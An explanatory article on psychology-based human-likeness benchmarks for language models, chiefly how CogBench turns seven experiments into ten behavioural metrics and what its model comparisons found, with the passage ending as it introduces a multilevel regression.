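# Human-likeness benchmarks for language models: how behavioural metrics are built and what a shift towards human profiles shows

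## What it means to score a language model for human-likeness

A human-likeness benchmark is a collection of psychology experiments that researchers run on language models to compare the models' behaviour with that of people who took part in the same experiments. Most tests of language models count correct answers, but these benchmarks also measure how a model goes about a task, such as how much it explores, how quickly it shifts after a loss and how much risk it takes. Researchers are interested partly for practical reasons, because some uses need a model that behaves as people do, not just one that performs well. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) lists simulated patients for training psychiatrists, forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy, and models of how students learn.

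A score alone can hide a difference in strategy. Suppose an agent has ten pulls on three slot machines that pay an average of 5, 6 and 2 dollars a pull. One agent happens to start on the 5-dollar machine and stays there, for an expected total of 50 dollars. Another tries every machine twice, for an expected 26 dollars, then uses its four remaining pulls on the best one for another 24, which also makes 50. With ten more pulls each, the second agent would finish 10 dollars ahead on average.

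The winnings are a performance metric, the score that participants are told to maximise. A behavioural metric is a number that describes how an agent does the task. Here it could simply be the number of different machines tried, which is one for the first agent and three for the second. The same problem also occurs with real models. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of seven experiments, includes a game in which pumping up a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, one plain and one trained for chat, got the same score in this game with opposite levels of risk-taking.

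### Running an experiment in text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. To run an experiment on one, researchers describe the experiment in words. One CogBench prompt describes a casino with two slot machines, J and F, and lists their payouts so far: 15 dollars from J, 37 and 28 from F, 11 from J. It then gives the goal and the question of which machine to play, and ends with the first word of the answer, "Machine". The letter the model adds next counts as its choice. In longer games, a script calculates the payout, adds it and the choice to the list, and submits the updated text for the next round. The result is the same kind of record that a human participant produces, so researchers can analyse it in the same way.

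The model itself doesn't change between rounds, so it can learn about the machines only from the list in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Coda-Forno and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its output, to zero. The same prompt then always gets the same answer, and any variation in the model's choices comes from variation in the prompts. This matters for comparisons with people, who don't always make the same choice when given the same information.

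Researchers can also replay a person's session instead of letting the model play for itself. The prompt then contains everything the participant read, chose and won up to a given trial, and the researchers look up the probability that the model assigns to what the participant did next. This is a controlled comparison, since the model and the person face the same situation. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *mini-psych-agent* that replay hides the effects of the model's own choices. After every trial, the prompt continues with what the person did, so the model's odd choices never have consequences and its errors never compound. The transcript may even state that "you" chose option A where the model would almost certainly have chosen B.

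Letting the model play exposes those errors, but the model can then reach situations that no participant faced, where there is no human choice to compare with. Cao and colleagues address this by training a small neural network on human data for each of 25 tasks and using its predictions in place of the missing human choices. The comparison is then only as good as the network's predictions for situations outside its data.

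Two research groups use opposite terms for letting a model's own choices shape what follows. Cao and colleagues call this "closed-loop", while Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) call it "open-loop" in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. That paper introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on records of human choices.

### Kinds of model, and a measure of prediction

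A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually a very large amount of it. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. It includes instruction-tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Finetuning means further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset, which in this field is usually a record of human choices. Finetuning on human choices is itself a form of post-training, but it trains a model like Centaur to give the answers that people gave, rather than to give good answers as an assistant does.

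The usual measure of how well a model predicts people's behaviour is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what a person actually did. Lower is better. Suppose a participant chooses between two machines three times, and the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the machines she picked. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 0.88. A model that always gives each machine a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The first model scores worse, even though it favoured the machine she picked two times out of three, because it gave her third choice a probability of only 0.1.

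NLL values are comparable only on the same data. Random guessing among three options, for example, gives an NLL of 1.10 per choice. Some papers report the average, while others report the sum over a whole dataset, which can reach tens of thousands.

To score well on this measure, a model must also reproduce people's errors. Take a question with two answers on which 70 per cent of people make the same mistake. A model that puts 0.99 on the correct answer gets an average NLL of about 3.2, while a model that puts 0.7 on the mistake gets 0.61, the best possible score. A model that is nearly certain of either answer scores worse than one that matches the split between people. Binz and colleagues accordingly count errors and variance as part of the human behaviour that a model should mimic.

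Some questions have no right answer, so human responses are the only standard for scoring a model's answers. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes judgements about who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome.

### Three senses of alignment

Papers in this area use "alignment" in three senses. One is behavioural alignment, the similarity between what a model does and what people do. Binz and colleagues (2026) distinguish it in a footnote from the sense common in AI safety, where a model is aligned if it complies with human preferences and values.

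Brain alignment measures how well a model's internal activations predict human brain activity. Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, gave language models the same stories and sentences that people had read or heard in a brain scanner. They fitted a linear regression from the models' activations to the recorded brain activity, then used the correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out recordings as the score. As a behavioural measure, they tested whether readers slowed down on the words to which a model assigned low probability. Across 25 models, instruction-tuning raised the brain score by 6.2 per cent on average but did not comparably improve the match with reading times.

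So the two can move separately, at least on these measures. It is less certain whether instruction-tuning caused the brain result. Model size correlated with the brain score at 0.95 in the same study, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work that attributes such gains to scale, not instruction-tuning. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), reports that closer agreement between internal representations does not always bring better performance or more closely aligned behaviour, which is another reason not to infer one kind of similarity from another.

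Most readers will know alignment as value alignment. *Position* (2024), a review of research on alignment between people and AI, finds that researchers variously try to align AI with human intentions, preferences, instructions and values. It settles on values, meaning that AI systems should do what people morally ought to do. This goal can conflict directly with behavioural alignment. For example, people are prone to ignore base rates when they judge probabilities. A model that reproduces this habit matches human behaviour more closely, but gives worse advice to a patient who wants to know what a positive test result means. RLHF aims at human preferences, which doesn't guarantee that a model will also behave as people do, so its human-likeness has to be measured.

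### From GPT-3 to models trained on human choices

Early work tested a single model on individual experiments. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022; journal version 2023) began by giving GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, twelve short written problems from the psychology literature. On some, it made the classic human mistake. For example, it judged that Linda, a politically active woman, was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It correctly answered others that people usually get wrong, such as a logic puzzle that asks which cards to turn over to test a rule.

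GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly, and the study classed all twelve responses as human-like. This criterion was lenient because any response that was either correct or a common error counted, so a model that made no errors would also have passed. Binz and Schulz did not trust the result, since the problems are famous and GPT-3 had probably seen them or similar ones in its training text. When they listed the same four cards in a different order, GPT-3 switched from the correct answer to a wrong one.

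Binz and Schulz therefore turned to experiments in which a program generates each trial afresh. GPT-3 did somewhat worse than people over more than 13,000 choices between gambles and showed three of the six biases tested. The most telling result came from the horizon task, a game with two slot machines. It measured regret, the gap between the expected payout of the better machine and that of the machine chosen. GPT-3's average regret was 2.72 against 3.24 for people, so it played better. But people try the less familiar machine more often when they have many rounds left to use what they learn, and GPT-3 showed no sign of doing so. It tended to return to the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suspected that this came partly from its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

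Two lines of work followed. One assembled experiments into batteries so that many models could be given the same tests. CogBench derived ten behavioural metrics from seven experiments. Its first version covered 35 models, and Coda-Forno and colleagues had extended it to 40 by publication. Later batteries are far larger. CogGym, for example, covers 258 experiments and 50 models, and it scores how closely a model's average responses track the human averages. On text experiments, the best model reached an R² (squared correlation) of 0.59, compared with a reliability of 0.93 for the human data, estimated by splitting the participants into halves. Wu and colleagues also found that newer models improve much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics and coding.

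The other line of work tried to remove the discrepancy by training. Binz and Schulz (2024), in *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models*, started from the finding that GPT-3 did not explore the way people do. They fed descriptions of gambles and of the horizon task to LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained a linear layer on the activations of its last hidden layer to predict people's choices. LLaMA alone predicted these choices at close to chance level. The added layer cut the total negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the gambles from about 96,200 to 48,000, slightly better than the 49,400 of a specialised psychological model of such choices.

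The finetuned model also behaved more like people when it made its own choices. Its regret in the horizon task was 2.38, compared with 2.33 for people and 7.21 for the unmodified LLaMA, and it now favoured the less familiar machine when more rounds remained. Binz and Schulz named it CENTaUR. The 2025 model Centaur belongs to a separate, much larger project and was finetuned on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices from 160 experiments.

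### What each kind of evidence can answer

Studies using different measures of human-likeness have reached opposite results on whether post-training makes language models more like people. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models with RLHF were closer to the average human on their ten metrics than models without it. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with data from about 208,000 participants, and found that post-trained models predicted human choices worse than the base models they came from. The two studies also used different models and experiments, so neither refutes the other. A behavioural profile, which is a list of behavioural metrics, shows whether a model's habits are close to the average person's on those metrics, but it can miss anything they don't capture. Scoring a model on how well it predicts individual choices uses every trial and accounts for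 differences between people. However, this is usually done by replaying a person's earlier choices to the model, so it doesn't show how the model would behave when making its own.

Comparing errors can show whether a model goes wrong where people do. A model may show the same overall effect as people and still make different errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a memory task in which participants must spot repeated items. Like people, the models responded more to deceptive near-repeats than to control items, but they raised far more false alarms on ordinary items than people did.

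A model that predicts participants' behaviour well may be relying on some regularity in the transcripts and not on the task. Researchers can check this by removing or changing the instructions. If the predictions stay the same, the model was not using the instructions. Tests on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) tasks show whether a gain from finetuning extends beyond the experiments in the training data. Ordinary ability benchmarks, run before and after finetuning, show whether the model lost other abilities.

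## From psychology experiment to number: CogBench's seven tasks and ten metrics

Each CogBench metric is calculated from a list of choices or estimates that a language model made. In the balloon game, Coda-Forno and colleagues average the number of pumps per balloon. In most other tasks, they fit a small statistical model to the list and report one of its parameters. The table shows the seven tasks, their ten behavioural metrics, and how many times each language model does each task by default.

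| Task | What the agent does | Behavioural metrics | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which of two urns a ball came from | Prior weight, likelihood weight | 100 |
| Horizon task | Picks a slot machine with one or six choices left | Directed exploration, random exploration | 100 |
| Restless bandit | Picks between two machines that swap quality, and rates its confidence | Meta-cognition | 10 |
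| Instrumental learning | Learns which machines pay in four casinos | Learning rate, optimism bias | 10 |
| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship, then a trading partner | Model-basedness | 100 |
| Temporal discounting | Picks between a sum now and a sum later | Temporal discounting | 1 |
| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon or stops | Risk-taking | 10 |

Every task except temporal discounting also has a performance metric, such as the money won.

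### Weighing the wheel against the ball

In the probabilistic reasoning task, the agent reads that another person spins a wheel with ten equal sections, each labelled F or J. The result determines which of two urns, F or J, the person draws a ball from. The agent learns the ball's colour but not its urn, and estimates the probability that it came from urn F. In the paper's example, six sections of the wheel are labelled F and four are labelled J. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J holds two red and eight blue. The person draws a red ball.

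The wheel gives the prior, which is the probability of urn F before anyone sees the ball: 0.6. The contents of the urns give the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of drawing red from each urn: 0.8 from F and 0.2 from J. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(F \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857$$

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The wheel gives odds of 6 to 4, or 1.5, on F. A red ball is four times as likely from F as from J. Multiplying the two gives odds of 6 to 1 on F, or a probability of 0.857.

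People often give one or both of these numbers too little weight. A generalised version of Bayes' rule allows for this by raising each number to a power, which is its weight. An agent that gives the wheel a weight of 1 and the ball a weight of 0.5 gets 1.5 × 4^0.5 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, so it answers 0.75. A weight of 1 on both is Bayes' rule. A weight of 0 means the agent ignores that piece of information, and a weight above 1 means it overreacts to it. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) traces this form to work by Grether in 1980, and *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (2016) extends it to sequences of observations with separate weights.

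Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers, so ordinary linear regression can estimate them:

$$\log\frac{P(F \mid \text{ball})}{1-P(F \mid \text{ball})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{P(F)}{1-P(F)} + \beta_2 \log\frac{P(\text{ball} \mid F)}{P(\text{ball} \mid J)}$$

The left side comes from the agent's answer, and the two logarithms on the right come from the wheel and the urns. CogBench reports β₁ as the prior weight and β₂ as the likelihood weight. β₀ captures any constant bias towards one urn.

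A single answer can't determine both weights. With no constant lean, the answer of 0.75 gives the equation 1.10 = 0.41β₁ + 1.39β₂, which many pairs of weights satisfy. An agent gives this answer if it puts a weight of 1 on the wheel and 0.5 on the ball, 0.61 on both, or 0 on the wheel and 0.79 on the ball. All three agents also get the same performance score, which is 1 minus the distance between their answer and the Bayesian one.

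A second problem distinguishes the three agents. If the wheel is split 5/5 and the urns stay the same, the wheel gives no information and only β₂ matters, so the agents answer 0.67, 0.70 and 0.75. The regression must also estimate β₀, so it needs at least three suitably different problems. In practice it needs many more, because answers are rounded and not perfectly consistent.

CogBench therefore varies both sources of information, using probabilities from an earlier study of people. In some problems the urns are informative (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9) and the wheel is even or nearly so (0.5 or 0.6), and in others these ranges are swapped. Psychologists also vary both sources by combining every level of one with every level of the other. *Probabilistic Inference*, for example, gave 16 students all four combinations of two priors and two likelihoods.

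Participants in the earlier study improved at the task with training, so Coda-Forno and colleagues used only each person's first trial to measure how an agent weighs the two sources by default. On that measure, people give the wheel and the ball similar weights, both below 1, which psychologists call system neglect.

### Exploring with one choice left or six

In the horizon task, the experimenter chooses which of two machines the agent uses for the first four plays. The agent sees either two payouts from each machine, or one from one machine and three from the other. It then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices left, because the agent can use what it learns in later choices.

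The analysis uses only the first free choice. After that, agents have seen different payouts because they have made different choices, and the comparison is no longer clean. Coda-Forno and colleagues follow the method of Binz and Schulz, who fitted a logistic regression of this form:

$$P(\text{choice}) = \sigma(b + w_1 \Delta R + w_2 h + w_3 \Delta R\, h)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, ΔR is the difference between the average payouts the agent has seen, and h is 1 if six choices remain and 0 if only one does. The researchers fit the equation separately for games with unequal information and games with equal information.

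In the unequal games, the regression predicts whether the agent chooses the machine it has seen only once. The metric for directed exploration, w₂, measures how much more the agent favours that machine when it has six choices left. In the equal games, the agent has seen both machines equally often, so choosing the one with the lower average gives it no extra information. The metric for random exploration, w₃, measures how much the agent's sensitivity to payouts changes when more choices remain.

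For people, w₃ is negative, meaning that their choices depend less on the payouts seen so far when they have time to explore. GPT-3's w₁ was 0.18 per dollar. Leaving the other terms aside, it would therefore pick a machine with a 10-dollar advantage about 86 per cent of the time. If, hypothetically, its sensitivity fell to 0.10 in the long games, the rate would drop to 73 per cent. Its sensitivity actually fell by 0.02, which would lower the rate to 83 per cent, and Binz and Schulz could not distinguish that change from zero.

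These estimates require many games. Binz and Schulz ran 3,200, while CogBench used 100 runs. If each run is one game, as in Binz and Schulz's study, each of the two regressions estimates four coefficients from only about 50 first choices.

### Confidence when the better machine keeps changing

Psychologists call a slot machine a "bandit", and a restless bandit is one whose payouts change over time. In this task, one machine pays an average of 60 dollars and the other 40, both with a standard deviation of 8, and they swap averages every 18 to 22 trials. About 89 per cent of payouts fall on the expected side of 50, so it is fairly easy to work out which machine is better, and the hard part is noticing a swap.

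After each choice, the agent reports how confident it is that it picked the better machine. Coda-Forno and colleagues score these reports with a formula known as the adjusted QSR, or quadratic scoring rule:

$$\text{QSR} = 1 - (\text{accuracy} - \text{scaled confidence})^2$$

Accuracy is 1 on a trial where the agent picked the better machine and 0 otherwise. The best score therefore goes to an agent that is fully confident when right and not at all confident when wrong. Before applying the formula, the researchers stretch each agent's reports to fill the range from 0 to 1:

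$$\text{scaled confidence} = \frac{\text{confidence} - \text{lowest reported}}{\text{highest reported} - \text{lowest reported}}$$

People gave their confidence in steps on a rating scale, while the models gave a number between 0 and 1. Stretching puts the two in the same units, but it also removes overconfidence from the score. Suppose a model's reports run only from 0.80 to 0.90, and it reports 0.80 on a trial it gets wrong. Without stretching, it scores 0.36 on that trial. With stretching, its confidence becomes 0 and it gets a perfect score of 1, although it was 80 per cent sure of a wrong answer. One extreme report can also change every other score, because it resets the end of the range.

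If a model reports the same confidence on every trial, the formula divides by zero and the metric is undefined. A similar problem arose in a CogBattery task in which models classify strings of letters and bet on each answer. Hou and colleagues found that 37 of 54 models always placed the same bet, so they left the comparison between high and low bets undefined for those models.

The score also mixes self-knowledge with skill. An agent whose scaled confidence is close to 1 on nearly every trial, whether it is right or wrong, gets an average score about equal to its accuracy. It scores about 0.9 if it is right 90 per cent of the time and about 0.6 if it is right 60 per cent of the time, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. CogBattery avoids this particular problem by measuring the chance that a randomly picked correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly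 picked wrong one.

### Learning from wins and losses

In the instrumental learning task, the agent visits four casinos 24 times each, in mixed order. Each casino has two machines, and each machine pays 1 dollar with a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25, and otherwise nothing. The two machines have the same probability in two of the casinos and different probabilities in the other two.

Coda-Forno and colleagues fit the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from rewards. It gives each machine an estimated value V and updates it after every play:

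$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The prediction error is the payout r minus the estimate V, so it is positive when the machine pays more than expected. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With a learning rate of 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a win and falls to 0.455 after a loss on the next try. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate would always equal the latest payout. A softmax function turns the two machines' estimates into choice probabilities, giving the higher estimate the higher probability. The researchers report the α that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the agent's actual choices.

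To measure optimism bias, they fit the model again with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises:

$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}(r - V) & \text{if } r > V \\ \alpha^{-}(r - V) & \text{if } r < V \end{cases}$$

The metric is α⁺ − α⁻, which is 0.3 for an agent with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1. A win raises this agent's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, but a loss then lowers it only to 0.63. Over time the agent overvalues poor machines, and its estimate for one that pays out a quarter of the time settles around 0.57. People typically learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, though the gap is smaller than in this invented example.

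The fit produces a learning rate for any list of choices, including one from an agent that doesn't learn this way. For example, an agent that tends to repeat its last choice will often stay with a machine after a loss, and the best fit may then have a low α⁻, which looks like optimism. A high optimism bias in a language model could therefore come from repetition, and including a separate term for repetition in the fit would help distinguish it from optimism.

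### Planning a trip to another planet

The two-step task tests whether an agent uses its knowledge of how the task works. On each of 20 days, the agent boards a spaceship to planet X or Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise lands on the other one. The agent then trades with one of two aliens there and gets either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of offering treasure changes gradually.

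Suppose the agent boards the ship to Y, ends up on X and finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever worked, so it becomes more likely to board the ship to Y again. A model-based learner considers how the treasure came about. It was on X, and the ship to X is the more reliable way to get there, so this learner becomes more likely to switch ships. ("Model" here means a mental model of the task, not a language model.)

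Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore look at how often the agent boards the same ship as the day before:

$$\text{stay} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{reward} + b_2\,\text{common} + b_3\,(\text{reward} \times \text{common})$$

"Reward" is 1 if the last trip brought treasure, and "common" is 1 if the ship went where it usually goes. The metric for model-basedness is b₃, the interaction between the two. The probabilities of staying in this table are invented:

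| Last trip | Model-free | Model-based | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Usual planet, junk | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Other planet, treasure | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Other planet, junk | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Interaction (b₃) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

b₃ is the effect of treasure after a usual trip minus its effect after an unusual one. For the model-free learner, treasure adds 0.30 in both cases, so b₃ is 0. For the model-based learner, it adds 0.40 after a usual trip and subtracts 0.40 after an unusual one, so b₃ is 0.80. People's scores usually fall in between.

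Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the two strategies earn the same amount of treasure on average in this task, so the performance metric can't distinguish between them.

### Patience and risk

In the temporal discounting task, the agent chooses between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The three main sets of questions cover gains of around $500, gains of around $5,000, and payments of around $500. Each set has five questions, and an agent sees at most three of them, depending on its answers. Four more questions test for known inconsistencies, such as being impatient about a delay that starts today but not about an equally long delay that starts in a year.

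Each main set gives a score from 0, if the agent always chose the later option, to 5, if it always chose the sooner one. The scores in between depend on where it switched. Each of the other four questions adds up to 1 point:

$$\text{score} = 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19 \quad \text{(always sooner)}$$

The total is hard to interpret because, for payments, the sooner option is to pay now. A person who cares little about the future would rather pay later, even if it costs more, so they score high on the two sets about gains and low on the set about payments. Someone who scores 19 always takes money immediately and always pays immediately.

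The example prompts in CogBench's appendix raise another problem. An agent that chooses 550 dollars in a year over 500 now is next offered 600 in a year. One that chooses 5,000 dollars now over 5,500 in a year is next offered 5,100 in a year. A consistent agent would give the same answer again, so these follow-up questions can't show where it would switch. This may be a slip in the appendix, but if the test itself runs this way, a consistent agent can only score 0 or 5 on each set about gains.

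In these examples, the sooner option is almost always listed first. A model that answered "option 1" to everything would score 18 out of 19 and look extremely impatient. Hou (2026) suspected a similar effect in *S1CogBench*, which tests models that pick directly from a list of options. In one task, a model can reveal the rewards on different routes without penalty before the program picks the best route. Four models stopped immediately in all 23,750 rounds, and "stop" was always the first option.

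In the balloon task, each pump adds a point, but a balloon that bursts loses all its points. There are three types of balloon, with a 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128 chance of bursting on the first pump. This chance rises with every further pump. The agent isn't told which type is most fragile and has to learn this from experience.

The original version of the task measures risk-taking by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Coda-Forno and colleagues changed this because some language models never stop pumping, so all their balloons burst and there is nothing left to average. CogBench instead averages the attempted pumps over all balloons. If an agent stops at 4 pumps on one balloon and 6 on another, and a third bursts on its 11th pump, the original measure is 5 and CogBench's is 7.

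The new measure gives a number for every agent, but a burst ends the count for that balloon. If every balloon bursts before 200 pumps, an agent that would have stopped at 200 gets the same result as one that would never have stopped. High scores therefore depend as much on how many pumps the balloons can take as on the agent's willingness to take risks.

It is still more informative than the score. In Hou's version of the game, three of seven openly available models earned 0.00 points. An agent gets that score if it never pumps or if it pumps until every balloon bursts.

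### Setting the average person at 1

The ten raw metrics are in different units. One is a number of pumps, another is a score out of 19, and several are regression coefficients. To put them on one chart, Coda-Forno and colleagues rescale each metric so that a random agent gets 0 and the average human gets 1:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

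Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random agent makes 2 pumps per balloon and the average person makes 10. A model that makes 6 pumps scores (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A model that makes 10 scores 1, a model that makes 14 scores 1.5, and a model that never pumps scores −0.25.

For a performance metric, 1.5 is better than 1 because the model beat the average person. For a behavioural metric, the most human-like score is 1. The models with 6 and 14 pumps are equally far from it, the first because it is more cautious than people and the second because it takes more risks. Similarly, a stronger optimism bias than people have doesn't make a model more human-like.

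A score of 1 also isn't necessarily rational. In the urn task, Bayes' rule requires a raw weight of 1, but people's weights are below 1. If the average person's weight on the ball were 0.6 (again invented) and a random agent's were 0, a perfect Bayesian would get a human-normalised score of 1.67 and appear too sensitive to evidence.

The rescaling can also reverse a metric's direction. People's coefficient for random exploration is negative, so dividing by it turns a more negative coefficient into a higher score. A higher score on the chart therefore means more exploration.

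When the average person is close to the random agent, the formula divides by a small number and exaggerates differences. If people averaged 2.5 pumps instead of 10, the model with 6 pumps would score 8, even though it would be only 3.5 pumps away from the average person.

The formula uses only the human average, so it ignores how much people differ. Hou and colleagues describe CogBench's use of human data as "Means, scaling only". If the average is 10 pumps and most people make between 3 and 17, a model that makes 14 is within the ordinary range. If nearly everyone makes between 9 and 11, the same model is outside that range, but it scores 1.5 in both cases. CogBattery distinguishes these cases when it compares distances across tasks, because it divides the gap between a model and the human average by the standard deviation among people.

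### What the test conditions do to the numbers

Running the models at temperature zero discards information about how close a choice was. A language model that had learned exactly how people play the horizon task might give the better-paying machine a probability of 0.86 in short games and 0.73 in long ones. At temperature zero, it would pick that machine every time in both. The extra randomness in long games would appear in its probabilities but not in its choices, so the metric for random exploration couldn't detect it. The regression would also have no best value for w₁, because when the choices contain no noise, a larger w₁ always fits slightly better.

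People don't behave like this. Wang and Wilson (2026) showed this in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* by giving 65 people the same horizon games twice without telling them. If a person's choice depended only on the payouts shown, it would be the same both times. If someone picked the lower-paying machine 20 per cent of the time purely by chance, the two choices would differ in 32 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). People's consistency was between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that the payouts shown accounted for at least 14 per cent of the variability in random exploration, leaving up to 86 per cent that might be truly random.

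At temperature zero, a model's choices depend only on the prompt, so any "random exploration" must come from details in the prompt that the regression leaves out, such as the order of the payouts or the letters on the machines. A model and a person can therefore have the same score on this metric for different reasons.

The rule for turning probabilities into choices can also change which model ranks first. Hou tested seven models on a card-sorting task whose correct rule changes without warning. When each model chose in its usual way, Nox was the most accurate, at 32.1 per cent. When every model had to take its most probable option, as at temperature zero, Minitaur, a small model finetuned on human choices, was the most accurate, at 34.3 per cent.

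CogBench also limits each standard answer to one token, a short piece of text such as a letter or a number. The urn question ends with "0." so that the model only has to fill in the decimals. If a model uses a separate token for each digit, this limit would cut an answer of 0.86 to 0.8, which is also the answer an agent would give if it ignored the wheel.

One-token answers are easy to process automatically, but they prevent a model from reasoning first. Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed five models up to 300 tokens, but some ignored the word limit and some became erratic. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised model-basedness by 65 per cent on average, and asking the models to identify the general principles first raised it by 119 per cent. The standard metrics therefore describe how a model behaves when it answers immediately, which is not how people now use reasoning models. CogBattery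 gives its three reasoning models up to 8,192 tokens for an answer.

The models of the time could also read only a limited amount of text at once, about 2,000 tokens for Falcon-40b. The prompt repeats the whole history of the game, so it gets longer with every trial. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the length limit as their reason for cutting the restless bandit from 400 trials to about 80, and the balloon task from 15 balloons of each type to 10. A person in the full restless bandit goes through 19 swaps, compared with three for a model in each run. Unless the human average uses only the early trials, it includes practice that the models never get.

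Repeating the history also gives models an advantage, because they can look back at what each machine paid, while people have to remember it. People's learning rates may partly reflect their forgetting of older results. A model has no such reason to favour recent results, so the same learning rate could have a different cause. *CogArena* (2026) criticises text versions of experiments in general, because people taking part online look at images and press keys under time pressure. It has AI agents do ten experiments in a web browser instead.

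The cover story may also affect the results. CogBench uses one for each task, such as a trip to a casino. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 actively avoided the less familiar option when the horizon task was about investment funds, but not when it was about a casino. They suggest that higher stakes might make caution sensible, although the underlying problem was the same. With only one cover story per task, we can't tell whether a metric describes the model's behaviour in general or only its behaviour in that setting.

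More runs make the metrics more precise, but at temperature zero this works only if the payouts, urns or letters change, because repeating an identical prompt adds no information. A program generates these afresh for six of the seven tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues count this as an advantage because it is hard to train a model on the answers when the questions keep changing. A model can still learn the format. Minitaur's training data, for instance, included other people's choices from the experiments behind Hou's horizon task.

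Temporal discounting is the exception, because its questions are fixed. One run is enough, since a second would give the same answers, but the metric is a single whole number based on 10 to 13 choices. A model may also have seen the questions, or human answers to them, in its training text.

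## What CogBench found when it compared models

In a February 2024 preprint, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave results for 35 language models, including the leading models of 2023 and many smaller open ones. They report the same main findings in the abstract of the larger published version. The best-known models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and Claude-2, Google's text-bison and Meta's LLaMA-2-70, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so these results describe an earlier generation.

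### Scores and strategies

Coda-Forno and colleagues describe seven well-known models in the most detail. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached human level on five of the six performance metrics. All seven models did well in the urn task and the four casinos, and all did badly in the balloon task. Their behaviour was less human-like than their performance, and none had human-like values on most of the ten behavioural metrics.

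In the horizon task, all the models except text-bison earned more than people, yet they explored less. A model can do both because the first four plays already give a rough idea of which machine pays more, and always picking the higher average avoids the random slips that cost people money. Earnings alone would make the models seem better than people at a task about exploration, even though they did little exploring.

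In the balloon task, the models either never pumped or never stopped pumping. Both behaviours earn nothing, which explains how LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version could get the same score with opposite levels of risk. Their scores were similar on the other tasks too, but the plain model strongly preferred money now, while the chat version was willing to wait and explored more randomly than people do. Meta made the chat version by training the plain one further, so this comparison comes closer than most to showing what chat training changes, although it is only one pair.

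Task performance and behavioural metrics rose together in two tasks. Models that did well in the restless bandit also had higher meta-cognition scores, though still below the human average. Part of this link comes from how the meta-cognition score is calculated, since it increases with accuracy as well as self-knowledge. In the two-step task, the proprietary models that collected plenty of treasure were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was well above the human level. Planning is unlikely to be the direct reason for their success, since model-based and model-free agents earn the same reward on average in this task. The more capable models may have been better both at keeping track of the game and at reasoning about the spaceships.

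All seven models gave much more weight to the wheel than to the ball, whereas people weigh the two similarly. Almost all the models had a strong optimism bias. Coda-Forno and colleagues take both results as signs of strong biases that are hard to alter. However, the models also tended to have high learning rates, which suggests the opposite, because a high learning rate means that estimates change quickly.

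### Size, RLHF and openness

Coda-Forno and colleagues then used regression to predict a metric from features of each model, such as its size, its training data and whether its developers used RLHF. An ordinary regression would treat the 35 models as independent, but 24 of them are LLaMA 2 models or descend from one. Five are versions of LLaMA-2-7 that differ mainly in how much text they can read at once. If LLaMA-2-7 happens to be cautious, these five probably are too, and counting all six as separate evidence would exaggerate the result. When the results of n models correlate at ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent models:

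$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), six related models are worth only 1.2 independent ones.

A multilevel regression allows for this by giving each family of models its own baseline. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

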